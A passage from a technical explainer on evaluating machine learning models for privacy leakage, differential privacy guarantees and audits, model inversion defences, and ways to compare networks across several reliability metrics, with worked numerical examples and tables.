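2. Score it on the rest, at the same false positive rate as the attack.
3. If it beats guessing, replace the non-members or, where enough of them resemble the members, reweight them.

Beating this classifier is not enough for an attack, because a better text-only classifier might exist, and the attack may get most of its score from dates and only a little from membership.

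Membership is also harder to define for text. Rando and colleagues point out that a model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and Wikipedia without training on the book. Training data contain many partial copies, so a document can be absent from the training set while most of its sentences are present.

### Whether the test can prove that a model used someone's data

In an experiment with random assignment, a successful attack shows that the training procedure leaks information about membership. The next section derives a lower bound on ε from how well the attack succeeds. Success does not show that an attacker could recover a record they do not already have, but membership itself can be sensitive, as with the clinic that trains only on patients with HIV.

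A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, as the defences above show, unless the same attack detected suitable canaries.

An author who suspects that a company trained on their novel faces a harder problem, since there is only one model and one novel. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* argues against using these attacks as proof. A positive result is convincing only if the test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the novel, and measuring how often that happens requires such models. Rando and colleagues agree that building these models is impractical for a large language model.

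Even and colleagues' reweighting can recover a sound estimate of average success, but an author needs the false positive rate for one particular text. A test with a false positive rate of 0.1% across all novels might give a false positive on every model for a novel full of famous quotations. And if a million authors each ran a test with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and almost none of their work had been used, we would expect about a thousand false positives.

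The objection seems right for text that the author did nothing to mark. An author who plans ahead can avoid it with a canary, such as a code drawn at random from a million possibilities and published on their web page. A model that was not trained on the page or a copy of it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that code among the 1,000 most probable of the million. This holds for any such model because the code was drawn at random. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and a code that appears only once may leave too weak a trace to detect. Long passages that the model reproduces word for word can also be strong evidence, provided that it could not have got them from somebody else's copy.

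### Removing exposed records exposes others

Deleting the most exposed records and retraining exposes others, as *The Privacy Onion Effect* found. Dorseuil and colleagues derived a formula for linear regression that suggests why. Leaving a record out of training raises the expected loss on it by approximately

2e²h / (n − k)

Here e is the record's distance from the true relationship between features and outcome, n is the number of records, and k is the number of features. The quantity h measures how unusual the record's features are compared with those of the other records. For a single feature with mean zero, h is the feature's square divided by its variance.

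Suppose the variance is 4 and a record has a feature value of 3, so h is 9/4, or 2.25. If deleting the most extreme records halves the variance, h doubles to 4.5, and the expected rise in loss that an attacker can exploit also doubles. The record has not changed, but it is now among the most unusual ones left. This is only a rough picture of the effect, because real networks are not linear and trimmed data no longer fit the formula's assumptions exactly.

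Other people's choices can affect a person's exposure even if nobody deletes anything. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of differential privacy in which each person picks their own limit. Training uses cautious people's records less often, so it uses everyone else's more often to keep the amount of data per step constant. Each person's formal limit still holds, but a single pair of ε and δ does not fully determine their risk. A group of participants could choose their limits to make a targeted person easier to identify, and such attacks succeeded against 62% of targets.

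## Checking a differential privacy guarantee

When a membership attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Differential privacy addresses this with a proof that limits what any attacker can learn about one record, whatever method they use. But the proof applies to the algorithm as specified, and the actual program may differ from it.

### A limit on every attack

A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible trained models,

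P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Suppose D contains a certain record and D′ does not, and let S be all the models that would make an attacker answer "member". The left side is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Exchanging D and D′ gives a second limit, which takes over when ε is large. Ignoring δ, the two together allow the following:

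| ε | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Highest share of correct guesses about a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other record. Nothing anyone does with the model later can weaken the limit unless they use the training data again. If the owner trains a second model on the same data, the combined ε is at most the sum of the two values.

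The δ term allows for rare failures. A program that published each record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and the invented classifier's 50,000 training images, it would publish an average of one image every two runs, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

### How DP-SGD works

In ordinary training, one unusual example can have a very large gradient and pull the weights a long way. DP-SGD limits that pull and then hides it in noise:

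1. Form a batch by including each training example independently with probability q.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shrink any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the shrunken gradients, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights.
5. After T steps, compute the total ε from q, σ, T and the chosen δ. This is called privacy accounting.

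*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives settings for CIFAR-10 of 2,500 steps, q = 0.082, C = 1 and σ = 2.62. Suppose an attacker sees the noisy sum at every step and measures it in the direction of the mislabelled frog's gradient. Over the run, the frog contributes up to 0.082 × 2,500 = 205 in that direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.62 × √2,500 = 131. The frog's contribution grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so longer training leaks more unless σ also rises. For these settings, ε is about 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

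Shrinking gradients and adding noise both make learning harder. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) reached 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks.

### What to state beside ε

A value of ε means little by itself. In the 2023 draft of NIST's guidance, Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if they differ in δ or in what they protect. They describe the draft as a first step towards standards, which do not yet exist. NIST published the guidance in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can be re-identified, a claim that buyers have had no agreed way to judge.

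Besides δ, a usable guarantee states three things:

- *The protected unit.* This may be a record, a passage of text or everything one person contributed. If the unit is one image and a person has five images in the data, an ε of 2 per image can mean an ε of 10 for the person.
- *The neighbouring relation*, which defines how two datasets may "differ in one record". One may have an extra record, or both may have the same size with one record replaced. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an ε of 2 under the first relation can become 4 under the second. The size of the dataset is secret under the first relation and public under the second.
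- *The assumptions of the accounting.* The usual calculation assumes that each example enters each batch independently. Many training programs shuffle the data and deal it out in fixed batches instead, which needs a different calculation. The accounting should also cover every use of the data. If a team trains 50 networks and publishes the best, the other 49 runs count too.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

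A privacy audit rearranges the limit on attacks:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If an attack finds 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, then ε is at least ln 100, or about 4.6, before allowing for sampling error. An audit refutes the claimed ε if it gives a lower bound above it, but a lower bound below the claimed ε is inconclusive because the attack may have been weak.

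Sampling error limits the lower bound on ε that an auditor can establish, even with a perfect attack. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 networks with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack is right every time. With 95% confidence for each rate, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% and the true positive rate as low as 99.7%. The auditor can therefore conclude only that ε is at least ln(0.997 / 0.003), or about 5.8. Showing that ε is at least 8 would take about 9,000 networks of each kind, again with no mistakes.

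This is the traditional design, and it is still the best one for small enough models. With the right canary and enough runs, its lower bound approaches the true ε. Training a large model even twice may take too much compute.

### Many canaries in one run

Steinke and colleagues replaced the many runs with many canaries. Their audit is a guessing game:

1. Toss a coin for each of m canaries to decide whether it goes into the training data.
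2. Train one model.
3. Score every canary, for instance by its loss.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about those in between.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), whatever the outcomes of the other guesses. The chance of at least k correct guesses is therefore no higher than the chance of at least k heads in the same number of flips of a coin that lands heads with that maximum probability. For example, if 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, the maximum probability is at least 88.3% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.883 / 0.117), or about 2.0.

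Steinke and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries. The auditor saw every training step and could insert artificial gradients. For true guarantees of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. When the auditor could insert only images and see only the final model, the bounds were looser, and they loosened further as the researchers added ordinary training data.

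Part of the gap comes from δ, because the proof has to cover strange algorithms that usually leak little but occasionally reveal many canaries at once. To rule these out with 95% confidence, the calculation multiplies δ by a factor that can exceed 1,000, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ can account for more than one percentage point of the correct guesses. In a simulation with normal noise and 100,000 canaries, the true ε was 4.38 but the best lower bound was 2.68.

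*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) argues that the main barrier to precise one-run audits is interference, where including one canary changes the score of another.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimises the canaries' pixels to make the canaries easy to detect, but does not try to prevent interference between them. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, do both. They pick training images that strongly affect their own score and barely affect one another's, then adjust the pixels so that the network represents the canaries in unrelated ways. This method cut the computation needed to make canaries by up to a factor of 100 and made attacks more successful. On networks trained with differential privacy, however, the lower bounds were within one standard deviation of those from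 the earlier method, and close to zero at ε = 1.

### Using the scores themselves

In the guessing game, a canary that scores just above the threshold counts the same as one that scores far above it, so Agrawal and colleagues use the scores themselves. In DP-SGD, a canary's score is a sum of thousands of noisy measurements, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. With the settings above, included canaries score about 1.6 standard deviations higher on average than excluded ones. The audit estimates the two normal curves from the scores, finds which pairs of curves are plausible given the sampling error, and reports the smallest ε that any plausible pair implies.

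At a true ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of 6.65. Steinke and colleagues' audit gave 3.33 on the same task, and a later refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri gave 4.70. The 6.65 bound depends on stronger assumptions. The auditor must see the noisy gradient at every step, and the bound is valid only if the scores are normally distributed. Agrawal and colleagues' checks support the normality assumption for DP-SGD, but it might not hold for a program with an unknown bug.

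### Audits without any training

An outsider who cannot influence training faces the same problem as in membership tests: known members and known non-members usually differ in date or style. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to correct a privacy audit for these differences.

Their corrections use a *propensity score*, the probability that a record is a member judging by its content alone. Suppose a book's text makes it 90% likely to be a member, or odds of 9 to 1. Access to a model with ε = 1 can multiply those odds by at most e, to about 24 to 1, or 96%. An auditor who was right about 96% of such books would therefore have no evidence against ε = 1. An auditor who assumed that membership was decided by fair coin tosses would wrongly conclude that ε is about 3.2.

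One correction adjusts each guess in this way. The other subtracts the difference between the two groups from the total, as a separate leak, which can be too cautious if the groups differ a lot. Cebere, Even and colleagues obtained lower bounds above zero for CIFAR-10 networks and a small GPT-2 model, using synthetic images and generated text as non-members. The main weakness is that the auditor must estimate the propensity score. If the estimate misses a real difference between the groups, the audit will count that difference as leakage from the model.

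| Design | Training runs | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One canary, many runs | Hundreds or thousands | Control of training | Cost |
| Many canaries, counted guesses | One | Control over which canaries enter | Bounds far below the true ε |
| Many canaries, normal curves | One | The noisy gradient of every step as well | Relies on the shape of the scores |
| Known members and non-members | None | The model's outputs and both sets of records | Relies on estimated propensity scores |

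### What audits have caught

Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in a DP-SGD program with a claimed guarantee of ε = 8. An audit catches an error if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real gradient limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
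| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the planned sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Counting the guesses revealed none of the three errors, although one of them nearly tripled ε. A one-run audit that finds nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

Reading the program's internal values is often more effective than attacking its output. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source differential privacy libraries this way and reported 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and substitutes the recorded outputs for the new ones. Everything outside the noise-adding steps should be identical in both runs, so any difference is a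 leak. The tool also compares the two runs' inputs to each noise-adding step. If the inputs differ by 2 and the program set its noise for a difference of at most 1, it adds too little noise.

The errors were mostly ordinary programming mistakes:

- SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in the data, as it should, and then computed its result from the original data.
- Synthcity's noise level could fall to zero under certain settings, so that it released the exact value.
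- MOSTLY AI's software could run two noisy calculations on the same column and count only one, which doubled the real ε.
- Diffprivlib took its list of classes from the private data, which reveals whether a rare class occurs there at all.
- Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact size of the dataset, which is secret if neighbouring datasets can differ in size. This matters mainly for small datasets. Somebody had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

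One of the errors, an accounting mistake in SmartNoise SQL, did no harm to privacy because it made the software report a larger privacy loss than necessary.

The tool found no violations in OpenDP, Google's library, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy or PipelineDP. This does not prove them correct, because a bug may appear only with data that nobody tried. The count of 13 is probably too low, since Cebere, Erb and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each implementation. They reported the bugs to the maintainers, so newer versions may have fixed them.

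Near and Darais recommend using existing libraries because differential privacy code, like cryptographic code, is easy to get wrong. That still seems right, but choosing a good library and testing it also matter.

### A language model trained with differential privacy

Developers often apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a language model. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuning data but not the far larger pretraining data, which the model may already have memorised.

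Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) is a model with 1 billion parameters that used DP-SGD for the whole of pretraining. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. To make the noise small relative to the gradients, each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences of text. These are the model's scores on three benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
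|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The gap to Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much privacy reduces performance, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design. The low trivia score is expected, since a fact that appears in only a few sequences is hard to learn when training limits what each sequence can contribute.

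The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. The developers cut long documents into several sequences, and some documents entered the training data up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the worst case is a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and an ε of 14, which rules out very little. A person whose details appear on many web pages has even less formal protection. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which the developers built without differential privacy.

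The developers also prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the 50-token suffixes that followed. It reproduced none of them, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. With 95% confidence, the reproduction rate is below about 3 in a million. The result is also encouraging for repeated texts, if the sample contained enough of them, but reproduction is a much less sensitive test than membership inference.

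### Large ε and weak measured leakage

Adding less noise can raise a network's accuracy, but it makes ε much larger. Aerni and colleagues tested a DP-SGD network with 88% accuracy. The attack's success rate implied an ε of at least ln(2.7% / 0.1%), or 3.3, but the proven upper limit was above 3,000. Researchers disagree about whether such a network counts as private.

Those who accept a large ε can argue that the proof assumes an unrealistic attacker, who sees the noisy gradient at every training step. Most real attackers see only the finished model. A model owner who rejected DP-SGD for its large ε might also choose a defence that leaks more.

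A single pair of ε and δ can also make a guarantee look weaker than it is. At ε = 8, the definition alone allows an attack to find 99.97% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But the accounting for DP-SGD gives the highest true positive rate allowed at every false positive rate, and for the CIFAR-10 settings above, that limit is only about 7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The large ε reflects what is allowed at far lower false positive rates. Publishing the full curve would settle much of the argument about values of ε near 8.

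It would not help at 3,000, where the proof rules out nothing of practical interest and all the evidence comes from attacks. New attacks have often broken defences that resisted every earlier one, and an audit covers only the canaries somebody thought to plant. Steinke and colleagues could not tell whether their weak results against finished models came from an overcautious proof or from poor attacks. If the attacks were poor, better ones will raise today's low measurements.

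Relying on measured leakage is therefore easier to justify when the owner can still respond to new attacks. A company that keeps its model behind an interface can withdraw it when a stronger attack appears, but it cannot withdraw published weights, so people in the training data stay exposed to every later attack. In both cases the company should report the proven ε beside the audit's lower bound, and should not present 3.3 as the privacy level of a network whose proven limit is above 3,000.

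## Comparing models on several measurements at once

Measuring all four properties takes a lot of computation, especially for memorisation and privacy, which can require hundreds of training runs. An evaluator could skip some of that work if a good score on one measurement implied a good score on another. Two large studies of image classifiers suggest that it rarely does, although neither measured memorisation or privacy.

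### Can one measurement stand in for another?

Corso and colleagues at Stanford scored 521 networks on three tasks: recognising animals in wildlife photographs, classifying land use in satellite images and detecting cancer in tissue images. They measured accuracy, calibration, adversarial robustness, robustness to a change in the source of the images, and the ability to flag unusual inputs.

A training method can shift several metrics at once, which would make them correlate even if they were unrelated among networks trained the same way. The researchers therefore grouped the networks into seven training methods, subtracted each group's average from its networks' scores, and correlated the differences. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one metric that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

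| Pair of metrics | Wildlife | Satellite | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy and adversarial robustness | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Calibration and adversarial robustness | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Calibration and robustness to a change of source | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

These R² values are too low for one metric to replace measuring the other. An R² of 0.06 means that knowing one metric reduces the typical error in predicting the other by only 3%, and an R² of 0.37 reduces it by 21%. The last row is also less informative than it looks, because the calibration score includes images from the changed sources, where a fall in accuracy tends to leave the network overconfident.

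Hesse and colleagues compared 326 ImageNet networks without controlling for training method. More accurate networks tended to be better calibrated and more robust to attacks, but calibration and adversarial robustness were not significantly correlated.

Such correlations depend heavily on which networks are in the collection. Among convolutional networks, those that resisted attacks better did worse on corrupted photographs, but among transformers, the more resistant networks did better. Earlier research had found that adversarial training improves calibration. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this with three pairs of older networks, where average ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09. In a more varied set of 11 pairs, their combined measure of calibration error rose slightly, from 0.0056 to 0.0068, though chance could easily explain the difference.

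### Training methods that help on several metrics

In the Stanford study, only adversarial training raised adversarial robustness substantially and consistently. Temperature scaling improved calibration and left the other metrics almost unchanged. According to CSET's summary of the study, almost all the changes to training improved only one metric.

The paper is more positive than the summary. Averaging the outputs of several networks raised the study's combined reliability score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.12. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and fine-tuning a pretrained network each raised it by about 0.08. The summary reports no clear effect of augmentation on calibration, whereas the paper reports that augmentation improved calibration more than any other metric. The paper's figures compare the best network in each group with the best ordinary one, so they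 show what a method can achieve, and a typical network may gain less. This comparison also favours groups with more networks.

Pretraining helped in both studies, but in different ways. Corso and colleagues found that it improved calibration and robustness to a change of source. Hesse and colleagues made 25 comparisons between ordinary networks and networks trained first without labels and then fine-tuned. With pretraining, average accuracy rose from 81% to 84% and relative accuracy on unusual kinds of image, such as sketches, rose from 0.58 to 0.73, but calibration did not improve.

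Hesse and colleagues' results on adversarial robustness need more caution, because their main test used only a single-step attack and a ten-step one. In that test, pretraining raised the share of accuracy that survives an attack from 0.16 to 0.24, but under the stronger AutoAttack the share stayed at 0.07. A long training recipe called A1 raised it from 0.12 to 0.47 in the main test, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues say the two tests lead to nearly the same conclusions. That is true of the direction of most effects, but most of A1's apparent robustness was due to the main test's attacks being weak.

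### Robustness and membership leakage

Adversarial training can make it easier to find out which images a network was trained on, an attack called membership inference. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that adversarially robust networks are often vulnerable to this attack, and Hayes (2020) examined how the vulnerability depends on the perturbation budget and the size of the training set. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) review the evidence in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*.

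One likely reason is that robustness often carries over poorly from training images to new ones. Suppose that, after adversarial retraining, the invented classifier withstands attacks on 95% of its training images but only 60% of its test images. An attacker who has the weights and an image can run PGD on it, then guess "member" if the network's answer stays correct and "non-member" otherwise. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 67.5% of these guesses are right. The original classifier labels 100% of its training images and 95% of its test images correctly, so guessing from whether the label is correct works only 52.5% of the time.

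This crude attack has a false positive rate of 60%, so a proper comparison of the two kinds of training would use a stronger attack on mislabelled canaries planted in both networks' training data.

Evidence is mixed on the reverse question of whether private training harms robustness. Torp and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, one by Tursynbek and colleagues and one by Boenisch and colleagues, which found that aspects of differentially private training can make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They also cite Zhang and Bu (2023), who showed that private networks can be robust. An evaluator therefore has to test each private network for robustness, using attacks that still work if its gradients are misleading.

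### Private training and calibration

Differentially private training can also make calibration worse, but this problem is much easier to fix. In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) reported that a private form of temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 3.1 on average.

Temperature scaling has to be private if the labelled examples used to fit the temperature are sensitive, because the fitted value depends on them. Fitting it uses part of the privacy budget, but only a small part, because the temperature is a single number, whereas private training adds noise to the gradient of every weight. Anyone comparing a private network with an ordinary one should therefore recalibrate both before concluding that private training has made the confidence estimates worse.

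### Model inversion, the other MIA

Privacy papers use the abbreviation MIA for two different attacks, membership inference and model inversion. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data, while model inversion starts with a class and tries to recover what its members look like.

A typical inversion attack on a face recogniser f uses an image generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face:

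1. Start from a random z and generate the face G(z).
2. Compute the recogniser's loss L(f(G(z)), c), where c is the person whose face the attacker wants.
3. Change z slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

The result is a face that the recogniser confidently identifies as that person, though it does not have to match any training photograph. Against the invented classifier, the same attack would produce a typical frog or truck, which would not harm anyone. The attack threatens privacy when the appearance of a class is sensitive, as in face recognition, where each class is one person.

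Torp and colleagues studied defences against inversion. They counted a reconstruction as successful if a separate recogniser identified the right person, and measured adversarial robustness with AutoAttack. These are their results for a 152-layer network trained on the faces of 530 celebrities:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Successful reconstructions | Robust accuracy at 0.13 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
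| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Penalising dependence on the input (BiDO) | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| Restricting the information that reaches the last layer (MID) | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning only the later layers (TL-DMI) | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

The attack recovered fewer faces from less robust networks. Across 18 networks, each undefended or protected by one of the first three defences, a formula based on test accuracy and robust accuracy at three budgets predicted the reconstruction rate with an R² of 0.93. Test accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction.

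The relationship is less firm than that figure suggests. The formula has five coefficients fitted to 18 networks, and R² fell to 0.63 when the researchers used another inversion attack. The relationship also did not hold for defences that work by disrupting the attack's gradients. The perturbation budgets were only about 0.6, 0.13 and 0.003 brightness levels, because all the networks had a robust accuracy of about zero at the usual 8 levels. The measured loss of robustness was therefore to changes far smaller than those in the standard benchmarks.

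Anti-adversarial training, which Torp and colleagues devised to test their explanation, reverses ordinary adversarial training. For each image x with label y, the program picks another class y′ and finds a tiny change δ that pushes the network towards y′. It then trains the network to answer y′ on the changed image, while still answering y on the original. The loss is

L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x + δ), y′)

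where λ sets the strength of the second term. This teaches the network to rely on faint patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to a person, so a face built from those patterns should not look like anyone.

To test whether this training causes the protection, the researchers trained ten networks, five of them chosen at random to use the new method. The reconstruction rate was 84% for the ordinary networks and 6.5% for the others, a difference far too large to be chance. The random assignment shows that the training method caused the drop, but not why. The faint patterns are a plausible explanation, but the method might instead make the recogniser's gradients less useful to the inversion attack, in which case a better attack might recover more faces. Earlier evidence supports a link with robustness, since Mejia and colleagues found in 2019 that inversion attacks that had failed on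 ordinary networks worked on adversarially trained ones.

### A network that passes one privacy test and fails the other

Torp and colleagues also trained a network on the celebrity photographs with the labels shuffled at random. It reproduced the shuffled labels for 99.6% of its training images, which it could do only by memorising them, and its test accuracy was 0.1%. The inversion attack failed completely on this network. They conclude that memorisation does not drive this kind of leak.

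That conclusion seems right for inversion, but their title claims more than the experiment shows. After shuffling, each class is a random mixture of people, so there is no common face to recover. The same network would be very vulnerable to a membership test. An attacker who has a photograph and its shuffled label could guess "member" whenever the network predicts that label. This would identify 99.6% of members and wrongly flag only about one in 530 new photographs with random labels. The claim that a model "resists MIAs" is meaningless without a named attack.

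### Making a fair comparison

Every score for a network should come from the same saved version, or checkpoint. Accuracy, calibration and memorisation change at different times during training, so a calibration score from one checkpoint and a leakage score from another describe two different models. This mistake is easy to make with membership tests, which often use networks trained on half the data. The evaluator should measure the accuracy, calibration and robustness of those networks on the same test images, rather than reuse figures from the network trained on all the data.

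Networks being compared should also have similar accuracy, because less accurate ones tend to leak less to inversion attacks even without a defence. Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training image, always at the same positions, and trained a network on what remained. The reconstruction rate was 59.2%, compared with 88.1% for an ordinary network. Most of that reduction came from lower accuracy, which was 91.0% for the new network and 95.8% for the ordinary one. When they stopped ordinary training early, at an accuracy of 91.7%, the reconstruction rate was 63.4%.

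Most defences have a setting that trades one property for another, so a single point says little about the method. A trade-off curve shows the results for a range of settings. For anti-adversarial training, five values of λ gave these results:

| λ | Test accuracy | Successful reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.04 | 93.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.06 | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.10 | 92.1% | 6.4% |
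| 0.15 | 89.9% | 7.1% |

Only 0.04 and 0.06 are worth considering, since 0.04 beats each of the other three on both measures. Each row is a single network, and most of the reconstruction rates cover only 75 of the 530 people, so small differences may be noise. A user comparing two defences should draw both curves and check whether one is better at every accuracy they would accept. If the curves cross, the better defence depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up. Adversarial training should be compared in the same way, because increasing robustness usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Methods that suppress memorisation should be too, because memorisation can help with rare cases.

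Some third feature of the defences could have caused the correlation between robustness and reconstruction across the 18 networks, so a causal claim needs an intervention. Randomly assigning training methods to networks removes this doubt about a method's total effect. To establish the mechanism as well, an experimenter would have to change the suspected cause and nothing else about training.

### What a single score hides

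Corso and colleagues average their five scores with equal weights, after dividing robust accuracy and accuracy on changed sources by ordinary accuracy. They warn that the average loses detail, but a worse problem is that a program can score well without looking at the image. The program described earlier, which answers "frog" with 10% confidence for every image, is an example. On a test with ten equally common classes, it scores 0.1 for accuracy and 0.5 for flagging unusual inputs, which is no better than guessing. It gets a perfect 1 for calibration, and also for both kinds of robustness because its answer never changes. Its average is 0.72 out of 1.

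Hesse and colleagues' QUBA score avoids adding up metrics with different scales. It expresses each metric as the number of standard deviations above or below the average network, and takes a weighted mean:

QUBA = Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the network's score on metric i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation over the collection, and wᵢ is the weight. The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better. Estimating the means and standard deviations from random subsets of 100 networks barely changed the ranking.

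When Hesse and colleagues replaced their own robustness test with AutoAttack, adversarially trained networks took over the top five places. Almost every ordinary network scored close to zero, so the standard deviation of the robustness scores shrank from 0.11 to 0.03. The new winner's robustness of 0.72 was therefore about 23 standard deviations above the mean. Adversarial robustness has only one eighteenth of the total weight, yet it contributed about 1.3 of the winner's overall score of 1.45. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark, and note that different weights would correct the ranking. But the weaker attacks in their original test had produced a wider spread of scores partly by overstating robustness.

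The choice of weights can change which model ranks first, even when everyone agrees on the measurements. Three invented networks, C, D and E, illustrate this. Leakage is the share of training-set members that an attack identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The figures in brackets show how many standard deviations better (+) or worse (−) each result is than an invented average.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Robust accuracy | Leakage |
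|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96% (+2) | 0.02 (+1) | 0% (−1.5) | 15% (−1) |
| D | 92% (0) | 0.04 (0) | 70% (+2) | 15% (−1) |
| E | 88% (−2) | 0.04 (0) | 20% (−0.5) | 2.5% (+1.5) |

The weighted means are:

| Weights | C | D | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.25 | D |
| Accuracy counts double | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.60 | C |
| Leakage counts double | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | E |

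Each network ranks first under a defensible set of weights. The choice between them depends on how much of one property the user will trade for another, and publishing only the combined score would hide that decision.

Some properties should not be traded for better results on others. If C is used as a content filter, its accuracy and calibration on ordinary pictures don't protect it from an attacker, because every attack on it succeeds. High accuracy also doesn't compensate a patient whose record leaks. It is better to set limits on worst-case failures like these, and to compare networks on the other measurements only if they meet those limits. Rabanser and colleagues made a similar choice for AI agents when they left safety out of their combined reliability score.

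Only D remains if the owner requires a robust accuracy of at least 50%, and only E remains if leakage must be at most 5%. If both limits apply, none of the three networks is good enough, although ranking them by an average would still put one first.

Limits can also separate networks that hardly differ, such as one with a robust accuracy of 49.9% and one with 50.1%. Corso and colleagues point out that acceptable failure rates depend on the use, from one in a billion flight hours in parts of aviation to much higher rates in some medical settings. D's 70% and E's 2.5% were measured using attacks, so both networks could still fail under a stronger attack. Where a failure would be serious, the owner should ask for a certificate or a differential privacy guarantee that meets the limit, then choose among the remaining networks by the expected cost of their ordinary mistakes.
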